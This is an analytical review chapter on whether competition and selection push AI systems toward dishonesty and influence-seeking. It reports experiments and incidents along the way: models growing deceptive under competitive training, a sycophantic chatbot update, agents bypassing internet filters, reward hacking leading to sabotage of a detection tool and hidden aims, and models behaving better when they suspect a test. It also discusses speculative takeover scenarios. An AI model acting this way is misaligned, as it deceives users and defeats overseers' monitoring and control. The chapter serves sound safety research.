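### Training models to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training for competitive success makes language models less honest. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two competing messages, and a simulated audience of twenty characters, all played by another language model, chose between them.

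El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In one, they retrained each model on the messages the majority preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written first. In the other, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages. For each of the three jobs, they trained on 1,024 items and tested on another 1,024. A third language model checked the new messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

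| Job and type of harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

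Nine of the ten rates rose, but most started low. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40 per cent, or about four more misleading pitches in a thousand. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled, by far the largest change. In one example, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the source article said at least 78.

The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these are results for Llama under two different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent. The abstract's election figures likewise combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation and populism.

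Llama's social media posts are the exception, because training made them both more popular and less false. The results also changed when El and Zou replaced the characters' life stories with demographic details such as age and income. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, by 18 and 19 per cent. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the effect is real but depends on the audience and the type of harm.

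El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, close to the simulated result. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing, though it doesn't show whether buyers would stay loyal to a seller who had misled them. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may penalise false claims.

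The experiment is good evidence for the drift in Part I but weak evidence for the claim that a state that brakes will rapidly fall behind. An untrained model competing with a trained one is a little like a state that refuses to optimise, and in the main experiment the trained models won only 50 to 58 per cent of the contests. That margin is too small to count as rapidly falling behind, although small margins can add up if customers keep moving to the winner.

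In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let small advantages accumulate. They gave arithmetic problems to populations of twenty AI agents, all running the same model with slightly different written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's. They never told the agents the rules or how they were doing.

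In one version of the market, agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote the starting average of 309 tokens lost about 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth round. Over twenty-five rounds, the average fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy, which was neither charged for nor rewarded, fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Agents that wrote less also did less reasoning. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

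In another version, writing was free but a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. Competition was harsh in both markets, but only the second had a payment rule that covered the quality people wanted, which is Christiano's point about measurement. A third set of runs, with random replacement and no payments, showed no significant change in accuracy, so the losses in the token market were probably due to selection and not to the experimenters' changes to the instructions. Still, the experimenters chose a task where accuracy and length were known to go together, and a real customer would soon notice that nine answers in ten were wrong.

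A third study offers mixed evidence that pressure itself makes AI systems dishonest. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents' instructions were to run their businesses profitably and did not mention honesty. The researchers classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, mostly because they contained false statements. Agents with falling revenue were not detectably more likely to send such emails, but the estimate is very imprecise and is consistent with anything from much lower odds to more than double the odds. Agents short of stock did send more, though that result weakened when other AI models classified the emails. Most of the false statements concerned past payments or deliveries, and the researchers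 could not tell deception from bad record-keeping, so some of the apparent effect of competition on honesty may be carelessness.

### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that optimized a faulty proxy, and fixed it within days. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week by OpenAI's count. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

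According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' clicks sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

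OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none tested for flattery. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

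This supports Shulman's view that people would use the means they still have to undo such harms. But anyone could recognise the flattery, and OpenAI could easily go back to the previous version, whereas Part I is about later failures that look like success even to experts. The episode also casts some doubt on Shah's hope that AI will strengthen human reasoning, since OpenAI says many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and the update had made it worse at telling them when they were wrong.

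OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block future launches based on human judgement even when the metrics are good. The new tests are also proxies, which a model can learn to satisfy in unintended ways. Letting testers overrule the metrics is a more reliable safeguard as long as the testers can still sense that something is wrong. OpenAI's account does not mention competitors, but it shows a leading company withdrawing a product that its trial users had liked, without waiting for other companies to do the same.

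### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies paused some of their training. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

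OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access. Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked the decision instead to earlier incidents involving US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

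Anthropic had already decided against promising such restraint. In February 2026, it removed from its safety policy a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), by the news outlet Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Here a company applied to itself something close to Christiano's reasoning about states. This is evidence that the people running a leading laboratory believe restraint puts them at a serious disadvantage when rivals are near, or at least find it a respectable thing to say, but it doesn't show how large the disadvantage is.

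The pledge and the pauses are more consistent than they first appear. A company can accept a pause of a few weeks in some of its work, especially when its own systems are breaking into other organisations and might expose it to lawsuits. An open-ended promise to stop is riskier because the company can't know how long it will have to keep it or what its rivals will do in the meantime. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were also both holding back, which limited what either could lose to the other.

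So the pauses count against the crudest version of the braking claim, that competition makes any halt impossible. They are much weaker evidence about a state that stops for years. In the earlier example, where one economy grows by 2 per cent a year and its rival by 30, the rival is only 1.4 per cent larger after three weeks but eleven times as large after ten years. A pause of a few weeks can't show whether a long one would leave a state far behind, because the gap would be small either way.

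The companies also gave up much less than Christiano's braking state would. They paused some training and testing but did not withdraw AI from the economy, and their customers could keep using models already on sale. Both were near the front of the field and could lose some of their lead. At worst they would lose business, whereas a state may also face invasion. But a state can tax its citizens, close its markets and build up an army, so it may survive a disadvantage that would ruin a company.

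A fair test would need a country that kept proxy-optimising AI out of its economy and armed forces for years while similar neighbours adopted it. The AI would also have to be good enough to give those neighbours the advantage Christiano imagines. If he is right that the first phase would be short, there might be little time left by then to act on the result.

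## Christiano, 2019, Part II: how selection favors influence-seeking AI

In Part II of *What failure looks like*, competition works by selection, because whatever is good at gaining influence tends to end up with more of it. The scenario doesn't need a race between states. The competitors are AI systems and the patterns of behaviour tried out during training.

Christiano gives organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as familiar examples of influence-seekers. Officials who focus on getting promoted will tend to rise above colleagues who focus on serving the public, so a ministry can fill up with careerists without anyone intending it.

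### How training could keep an influence-seeker

Each version of a model tried during training has a policy, which determines what it does given what it observes. Christiano expects training eventually to reach policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals. Some of them might pursue influence, whatever task the developers intended. These policies would also score well, because developers deploy systems that do well and discard those that do badly, so a policy can gain influence by doing well.

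One reader found this circular because training rewards only the score, so it shouldn't matter that a good score leads to influence. A commenter answered with the example of a policy whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. This policy would do the task properly in order to survive training, and training would keep it just as it would keep a policy that cared about the task. On this account, training favors neither policy, and the influence-seeker gains its advantage after deployment, when it uses its position to expand and the other policy doesn't.

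Another commenter asked why an AI system playing a boat-racing game collected bonus items instead of finishing the race to fool its developers, if looking good to them was the best way to keep collecting. The system may have had no information about its developers. Christiano's argument applies only to policies that understand their own situation, so such a crude failure is little evidence for or against it.

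Christiano says "I don't know" how often training would produce an influence-seeker. He is worried because a wide variety of goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. Training changes a model gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before the model is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. However, a clever model that still misunderstands its goal slightly could improve its score either by understanding the goal better or by seeking influence a little more, and training would reinforce either change. He thinks it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

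### Why it would be hard to remove

Suppose a company runs a thousand AI purchasing agents and gives larger budgets to those its auditors judge honest. An honest agent will usually pass the audit. An influence-seeking agent that can work out what the auditors look for will also pass, and may do better because it puts more effort into passing. In Christiano's terms, if systems that seem nice are given more influence, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting influence, so a careless test can make things worse.

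Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seekers to an immune system. These efforts work only while the suppressor understands more than the influence-seeker. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people will need other AI systems to police them. Those systems come from the same kind of training, so some may be influence-seekers too. Christiano thinks it may help to avoid *end-to-end optimisation*, where developers train a whole system on its final results without understanding the parts. But once influence-seekers exist, they have more ways to expand in a messy world of many interacting systems.

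At first, influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful. They earn money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and try to make people happy. Now and then one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People understand the danger in general terms, but they can't measure it, and reducing it is expensive. A single firm or state that tried to reduce it would also face the kind of disadvantage that Part I attributes to slowing down.

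Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", Christiano's term for many systems failing together. Until then, an influence-seeking system could expect people to shut it down if it misbehaved. Once society is that dependent, the system may gain more from controlling what is left after a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when a few systems fail and the disturbance pushes others into conditions their training never covered. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order that nobody carries out, then discover that the forces they would use to respond also ignore them.

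Competition can also work against influence-seekers. Christiano writes that they can come to dominate a large system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". A company obsessed with growth rarely takes over an economy, because other companies want the same customers. So the argument has to explain why AI systems would not limit one another in the same way.

### What "influence" means

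As Carl Shulman pointed out in the comments, systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so selection favours them unless people weed them out. Persuasion is one of many methods they could use, and force is another. Shulman was correcting the explanation of the problem in a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, through which many people first heard of the post. Matthews took influence to mean influence over people, such as an entrepreneur winning over investors or a campaigner winning over legislators, so he expected machine learning to produce programs that are extremely good at persuasion.

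Christiano agreed and said his choice of word was probably to blame. He considered control of the military a central example of influence. He still preferred "influence" to "power" because it was more specific and less likely to start an argument about definitions.

Shulman also thought the post obscured how violent its ending was, since any effective army would by then consist of robots. Christiano accepted that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, but he didn't want readers to picture a clear-cut war between machines and a united humanity. He expected failure to come sooner, because there are easier ways to lose control than losing such a war. He also thought that emphasizing the war would make unity look like a solution, when he expected it only to buy time.

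### Would the systems police one another?

One commenter pointed out that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a breakdown, so they have reason to watch one another and make society more robust. He compared them to the world's leaders. If every leader launched a coup on the same day, the world might never recover, but they are very unlikely to do so because they have no way to coordinate.

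Another commenter replied that such things can happen without much coordination, as when many military commanders in early twentieth-century China became warlords at around the same time. On this view, the leaders of rich democracies refrain from coups mainly because a coup would leave them no better off than using the power they already have. An AI system might expect to gain more, particularly if it thought people would later take its influence away.

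The first commenter thought the answer depended on how much power each system had. If each had about as much as a company has today, it would be hard for enough of them to coordinate while the rest opposed them, but it would be fairly easy if each had as much as a country. A later reviewer of the post added that a system has reason to move before its rivals, and that a premature attempt would warn everyone else.

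These replies weaken the case for a sudden breakdown more than the case for losing control. AI systems that keep the peace among themselves are protecting an order in which they hold most of the influence, and they have no obvious reason to return that influence to people. Christiano's "bloodless" version requires only that they keep it. The breakdown is the least developed part of his story. One reader who returned to the post for examples found it so vague about which systems fail, and why people could not recover, that he lowered his confidence in it.

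### The economics of untrustworthy helpers

Economists have written extensively about people who rely on others with different interests, such as shareholders who rely on a manager. The *principal* delegates a task to the *agent*, who often knows more about it. An agent who is hard to monitor may be able to earn more than the minimum needed to get the work done, as when a mechanic charges for an unnecessary repair. Economists call the excess an *agency rent*.

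The economist Robin Hanson used this literature against Christiano soon after the post appeared, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He accepts that more capable AI may collect larger rents, but expects them to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, leaving people better off overall. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in a sense infinitely smart, yet they typically find modest losses. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and suspects the child would do better with cleverer ones.

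Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) that agents betray their principals whenever they can get away with it. He argues that Hanson's point depends entirely on whether institutions or rivals can stop AI systems from abusing their position. The young monarch's advisers have to contend with courts and with each other.

Carlier and Davidson (2020) examine the dispute most fully in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They asked Christiano whether his story implied enormous agency rents, and he said it did not. In his view, AI systems collect ordinary rents and people grow richer in absolute terms, much as Americans gain from a richer China. The danger he sees is that people lose their *share* of influence and may later face a conflict with systems that these rents have made powerful. Models of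 delegation don't cover that conflict. If a gardener saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the employer's loss doesn't count as an agency rent.

Carlier and Davidson conclude that the literature is consistent with Christiano's story but provides little evidence for or against it. They searched widely for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found only two. Hanson objected that one can accuse any economic theory of depending on its assumptions, and that people who think AI is a radically different case should have to show why. That demand is reasonable, but it applies to rents and doesn't give him a reason to think that agents who grow rich will stay peaceful.

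The size of the rents still matters because Christiano's systems would have nothing to accumulate without them. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) argues that people can't fully observe what today's language-model agents do, which would tend to raise rents. Competition would tend to lower them, because anyone can copy an AI system cheaply, so a principal could invite bids from several agents and choose the one that asks for the least. When a commenter pointed to a standard model with imperfect monitoring and no rents, Carlier and Davidson changed "will get some rents" to "could get some rents", but they still thought eliminating rents completely would take nearly perfect competition.

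Copies of one model may not compete very hard, though. Hanson lists ease of coordination among agents as something that makes delegation harder, and a thousand copies may be unusually good at predicting one another. An auction among them could then be less competitive than one would expect from the number of bidders. Using models from different developers would help, as long as they did not also learn to collude.

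### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Christiano mentions ecosystems only as an analogy. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will literally shape AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, relies on three conditions stated by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- *Variation*: individuals differ from one another. Companies, armies and private users will want different AI agents for different work.
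- *Retention*: each generation resembles the one before. Developers build new models from old ones, or at least reuse their designs and training data.
- *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others. Users adopt the AI agents that serve them best, or seem to, and competitors imitate them.

Christiano argues that the behaviour that spreads will often be selfish, meaning that it helps an AI system propagate at other people's expense, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so it will usually earn more. Or suppose a company can easily switch off one AI system, but relies on another so heavily that removing it would disrupt daily operations. When budgets are tight, the company will probably keep the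 second.

Hendrycks bases his conditions on the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copying is exact, the equation reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*

where *z* is an individual's trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

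Suppose, hypothetically, that *z* is 1 for an agent that will break the law when it expects to get away with it, and 0 for one that won't. The average of *z* is then the lawbreakers' share of the population. They start at 10 per cent, and each leaves an average of 1.2 copies per round, while each of the others leaves 1. The covariance between *z* and the number of copies is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.018. Dividing this by the average number of copies, 1.02, shows that the lawbreakers' share rises by about 1.8 percentage points in the first round. After twenty rounds it is about 81 per cent. Twenty human generations take several centuries, but Hendrycks thinks AI systems could pass through many generations in minutes.

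Inspectors can reverse this. If they find and delete one in five lawbreaking agents before each round of copying, the rest leave an average of 0.96 copies for each lawbreaker that entered the round, and the lawbreakers' share shrinks. If inspectors delete one in six, the share stays the same.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a similar reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but so do dogs, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more copies, including breeding, but the expectation of selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce. At present people decide which AI systems to build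 and release, so AI is closer to a domesticated animal than a wild one. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems in large steps, which makes AI development less like the gradual evolution of a species.

One of Hendrycks's own examples supports them. He describes web browsers as evolving, with Chrome spreading while Internet Explorer died out. Users left Internet Explorer because it was slow, unstable and vulnerable to attack. Intense competition favoured a safer product because users could notice the difference.

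Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be gravely dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry called it strange that people worried about AI neglect selection, a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures, in favour of more contested arguments about what any intelligent system would want.

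Boudry and Friederich are less convincing on deception, where the worry is that a clever AI system might realise what its breeders are looking for and hide its selfishness. They object that this assumes the system is already selfish, which the argument was supposed to explain, and that a Darwinian account would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but Christiano's argument requires only that training stumble on one capable influence-seeker and then fail to distinguish it from an honest system. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside as not Darwinian, but acknowledge that this would be little comfort if such a case ended in catastrophe.

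The result of the numerical example depends on whether inspectors keep finding at least one lawbreaker in six. Unlike a dog, an AI system might study the criteria used to select it, and the rate of detection could then fall as the systems improve.

### Two experiments on training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat in training also becomes untrustworthy in other ways. They started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They taught it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward on real tasks from Anthropic's training where cheating was possible. One trick was to make a program quit early with a code that the grader counted as success. Getting a reward this way, without doing the task, is called *reward hacking*.

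The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways they had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When they asked it about its goals, in about half of its answers it reasoned about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they had it work on the code for their own research project, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

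The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training on conversations. It behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but remained misaligned in tasks where it had to act on its own. This resembles Christiano's warning about rewarding systems that seem nice, although a simpler explanation is that the model learned to behave well only in the setting where it was trained. The sabotage is relevant to his claim about automated policing because the model weakened a tool meant to catch models like itself.

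One remedy was more encouraging. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The models trained with and without this permission both earned their rewards by cheating, but they behaved very differently otherwise. This supports Christiano's view that you can't tell from a score what kind of policy earned it. It also suggests that developers can sometimes steer training away from the bad kind with little effort, which counts against his more pessimistic possibility that influence-seeking would appear even if they tried hard to prevent it.

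The experiment doesn't show how often any of this happens in normal training, because the researchers gave the model the knowledge of cheating and chose tasks that allowed it. A model that sabotages code also isn't necessarily seeking influence. It may have learned something more like the role of a system that breaks rules.

In the other experiment, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research tried to train bad behaviour out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They trained the models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then looked for *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, in 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3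 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to this awareness, but the researchers could not say how much.

This study is the most direct evidence so far on whether selecting for good behaviour only produces systems that appear to behave well. Christiano's argument requires a system that can tell when people are judging it and behaves differently as a result, and these models do that to some extent. But a system can do this without seeking influence, just as people drive more carefully near a police car without seeking power. The study shows that a test can mislead its designers, but it doesn't show that the models were pursuing influence.

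Both experiments took place in laboratories, so they don't test what happens after deployment, when competition has most of its effect in Christiano's account. To test whether influence-seekers gain influence then, researchers would have to follow many systems over time and see whether the ones that win more money and authority are also the ones that game their audits. The last step in the account, an unrecoverable failure, is even harder to test because nobody can stage one. Evidence would have to come from smaller breakdowns, and Christiano warns that a society that is good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

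## Bostrom, 2019: technologies that reward striking first

The danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* comes mainly from incentives, whereas Christiano's influence-seeking systems spread by selection. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck, and points out that people can't uninvent a technology.

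Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to build one, any bright physics student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have eliminated the ingredients.

The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of its *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three parts:

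- *Weak preventive policing.* States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- *Weak global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
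- *Diverse motives.* Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

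### Who does the damage

In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as the easily made nuclear bomb, destruction becomes so easy that a few destructive people can cause it. Bostrom calls such people the apocalyptic residual and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion. Competition doesn't drive them, since they would act whatever anyone else did.

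A Type-2 vulnerability requires only ordinary actors with bad incentives, so it is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors can each devastate civilisation and have an incentive to take actions that could do so. In Type-2b, a great many actors each do slight harm, which adds up to devastation.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden danger and everyone is unlucky, as would happen if a physics experiment unexpectedly destroyed the planet. Even with perfect coordination, the people in charge would have gone ahead because they thought it was safe.

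### A first strike in numbers

Bostrom's example of Type-2a, "safe first strike", is a variation on the Cold War. Until the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards hitting the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis than they did later. Then both superpowers acquired a reasonably secure *second-strike capability*, meaning that enough weapons would survive an attack for them to hit back. Submarines helped most, because strategists thought it practically impossible to find and sink them all at once. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, if each explosion had destroyed other warheads over a wider area, and if nobody could have detected a launch in time to respond.

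Suppose state A values peace at 100 and being struck by state B at 0. Striking first would destroy B's weapons and leave A with 90. If A attacks now, it can be sure of striking before B does.

Let *q* be the probability that B will strike if A waits. Waiting is worth 100(1 − *q*) to A, while striking is worth 90, so striking is better once *q* is above 10 per cent. If A lost only 2 points by striking first, instead of 10, the threshold would be 2 per cent. In general, the threshold is A's loss from striking first divided by its loss from being struck.

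| Outcome for A | B cannot retaliate | B can retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| A waits and B does not strike | 100 | 100 |
| A waits and B strikes | 0 | 0 |
| A strikes first | 90 | 5 |
| Chance of a strike by B above which A should strike | 10% | 95% |

A can have reason to strike first even if it doesn't think B is aggressive. Suppose A sees a 5 per cent chance that B will attack out of malice or by mistake, which is low enough for A to wait. But B is making the same calculation and may have misjudged A. If A sees a further 6 per cent chance that B will attack purely out of fear of A, the total is 11 per cent and A should strike, even though both states prefer peace.

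Secure retaliation removes most of this incentive. If B can hit back from its submarines, striking first leaves A with 5, and A should wait unless it is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If A can retaliate too, B has equally little reason to strike, so *q* falls. But some ways of protecting one side's weapons frighten the other. Bostrom notes that a large force of missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack, but might also be large enough to disarm the enemy.

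Fear isn't the only possible motive. If conquest paid well enough, a state might attack a rival that posed no threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for a nuclear standoff in which waiting is safe. An attack is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of attacking. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a state with a 90 per cent chance of success needs a prize above about 12. With a 10 per cent chance, it needs one above 910. A more destructive war also raises the threshold, which is why nuclear weapons can keep the peace.

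These calculations seem to leave something out, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and didn't use it to attack the Soviet Union. Bostrom also quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for a period in the Cold War the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where they were. The United States may have been closer to being able to strike first safely than most people realised, and it still didn't attack. American leaders may have thought a Soviet attack very unlikely, or considered mass killing worse than a loss of 10 points out of 100.

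Scholars disagree about how much luck helped the superpowers avoid nuclear war. Bostrom cites one estimate that their chance of avoiding it was below 50 per cent, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk of war was consistently very low.

### Can AI find the missiles?

Bostrom shares Zwetsloot and Dafoe's worry that AI could expose hidden missiles. He writes that sensors, data processing, AI and drones already threaten to undermine deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. He relies on the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that greater accuracy and transparency are making nuclear forces less likely to survive an attack.

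*A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) gives reasons for caution about assuming that an attacker could destroy all of a state's mobile missile launchers. The attacker would have to find, identify and track every launcher, quickly enough for the information to be useful. If a state has 50 launchers and its enemy has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the enemy has only an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, the chance is only about 61 per cent, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

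*A Stable Nuclear Future* reports a view that networks of uncrewed craft in the air, on the surface and under water could make submarines much easier to threaten. This was a 2019 claim about what might become possible. AI has improved greatly since then, which should help separate signals from noise. But an attacker also needs sensors in the right places and a signal strong enough to detect, and better software doesn't guarantee either.

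A state may also lose confidence in its weapons before anyone can actually find them, and in the example above A acts on what it believes. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how a state might react by automating its retaliation, because hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond to an attack. The Soviet Union automated its retaliation with a system known as Dead Hand, and two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based system of this kind. Automation makes retaliation more certain, but a false alarm could then start a war. In 1983 the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise, and a state in that position needs time to confirm that it is seeing only an exercise.

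### Many small harms

"Worse global warming" is Bostrom's example of Type-2b. He imagines that the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, so that the world warms by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No driver or factory owner could cause this alone. Each gains a little by burning fuel, and anyone who stops loses that gain while barely changing the climate.

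Suppose some action saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their yearly income, and that civilisation collapses if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that an *X* below 1 per cent could be enough to tempt half the world. He bases this partly on how little most people give to global charity, though he allows that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to prevent it. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt half of them, that would prevent collapse only if *X* lay between 1 and 2 per cent.

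By 2019, efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions had achieved little worldwide, but the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had succeeded. The protocol's success, which Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote, shows that states can sometimes solve this kind of problem without a world government.

### Where an AI race fits

Bostrom places a race to build superintelligence under Type-2a. In a footnote, he describes a leading developer who must either launch an AI system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

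His fullest example of this kind of choice comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but further calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines instead that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have tested an atomic bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait and would gain a nuclear monopoly.

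An AI race resembles this case much more than it resembles "safe first strike", because the developer doesn't want to destroy anything and the danger it creates threatens the developer too. In a nuclear standoff, each side can make the other's attack pointless by protecting its own weapons, but this kind of secure retaliation has no obvious counterpart in an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out that an AI race has no credible second strike and that the expected size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to deploy.

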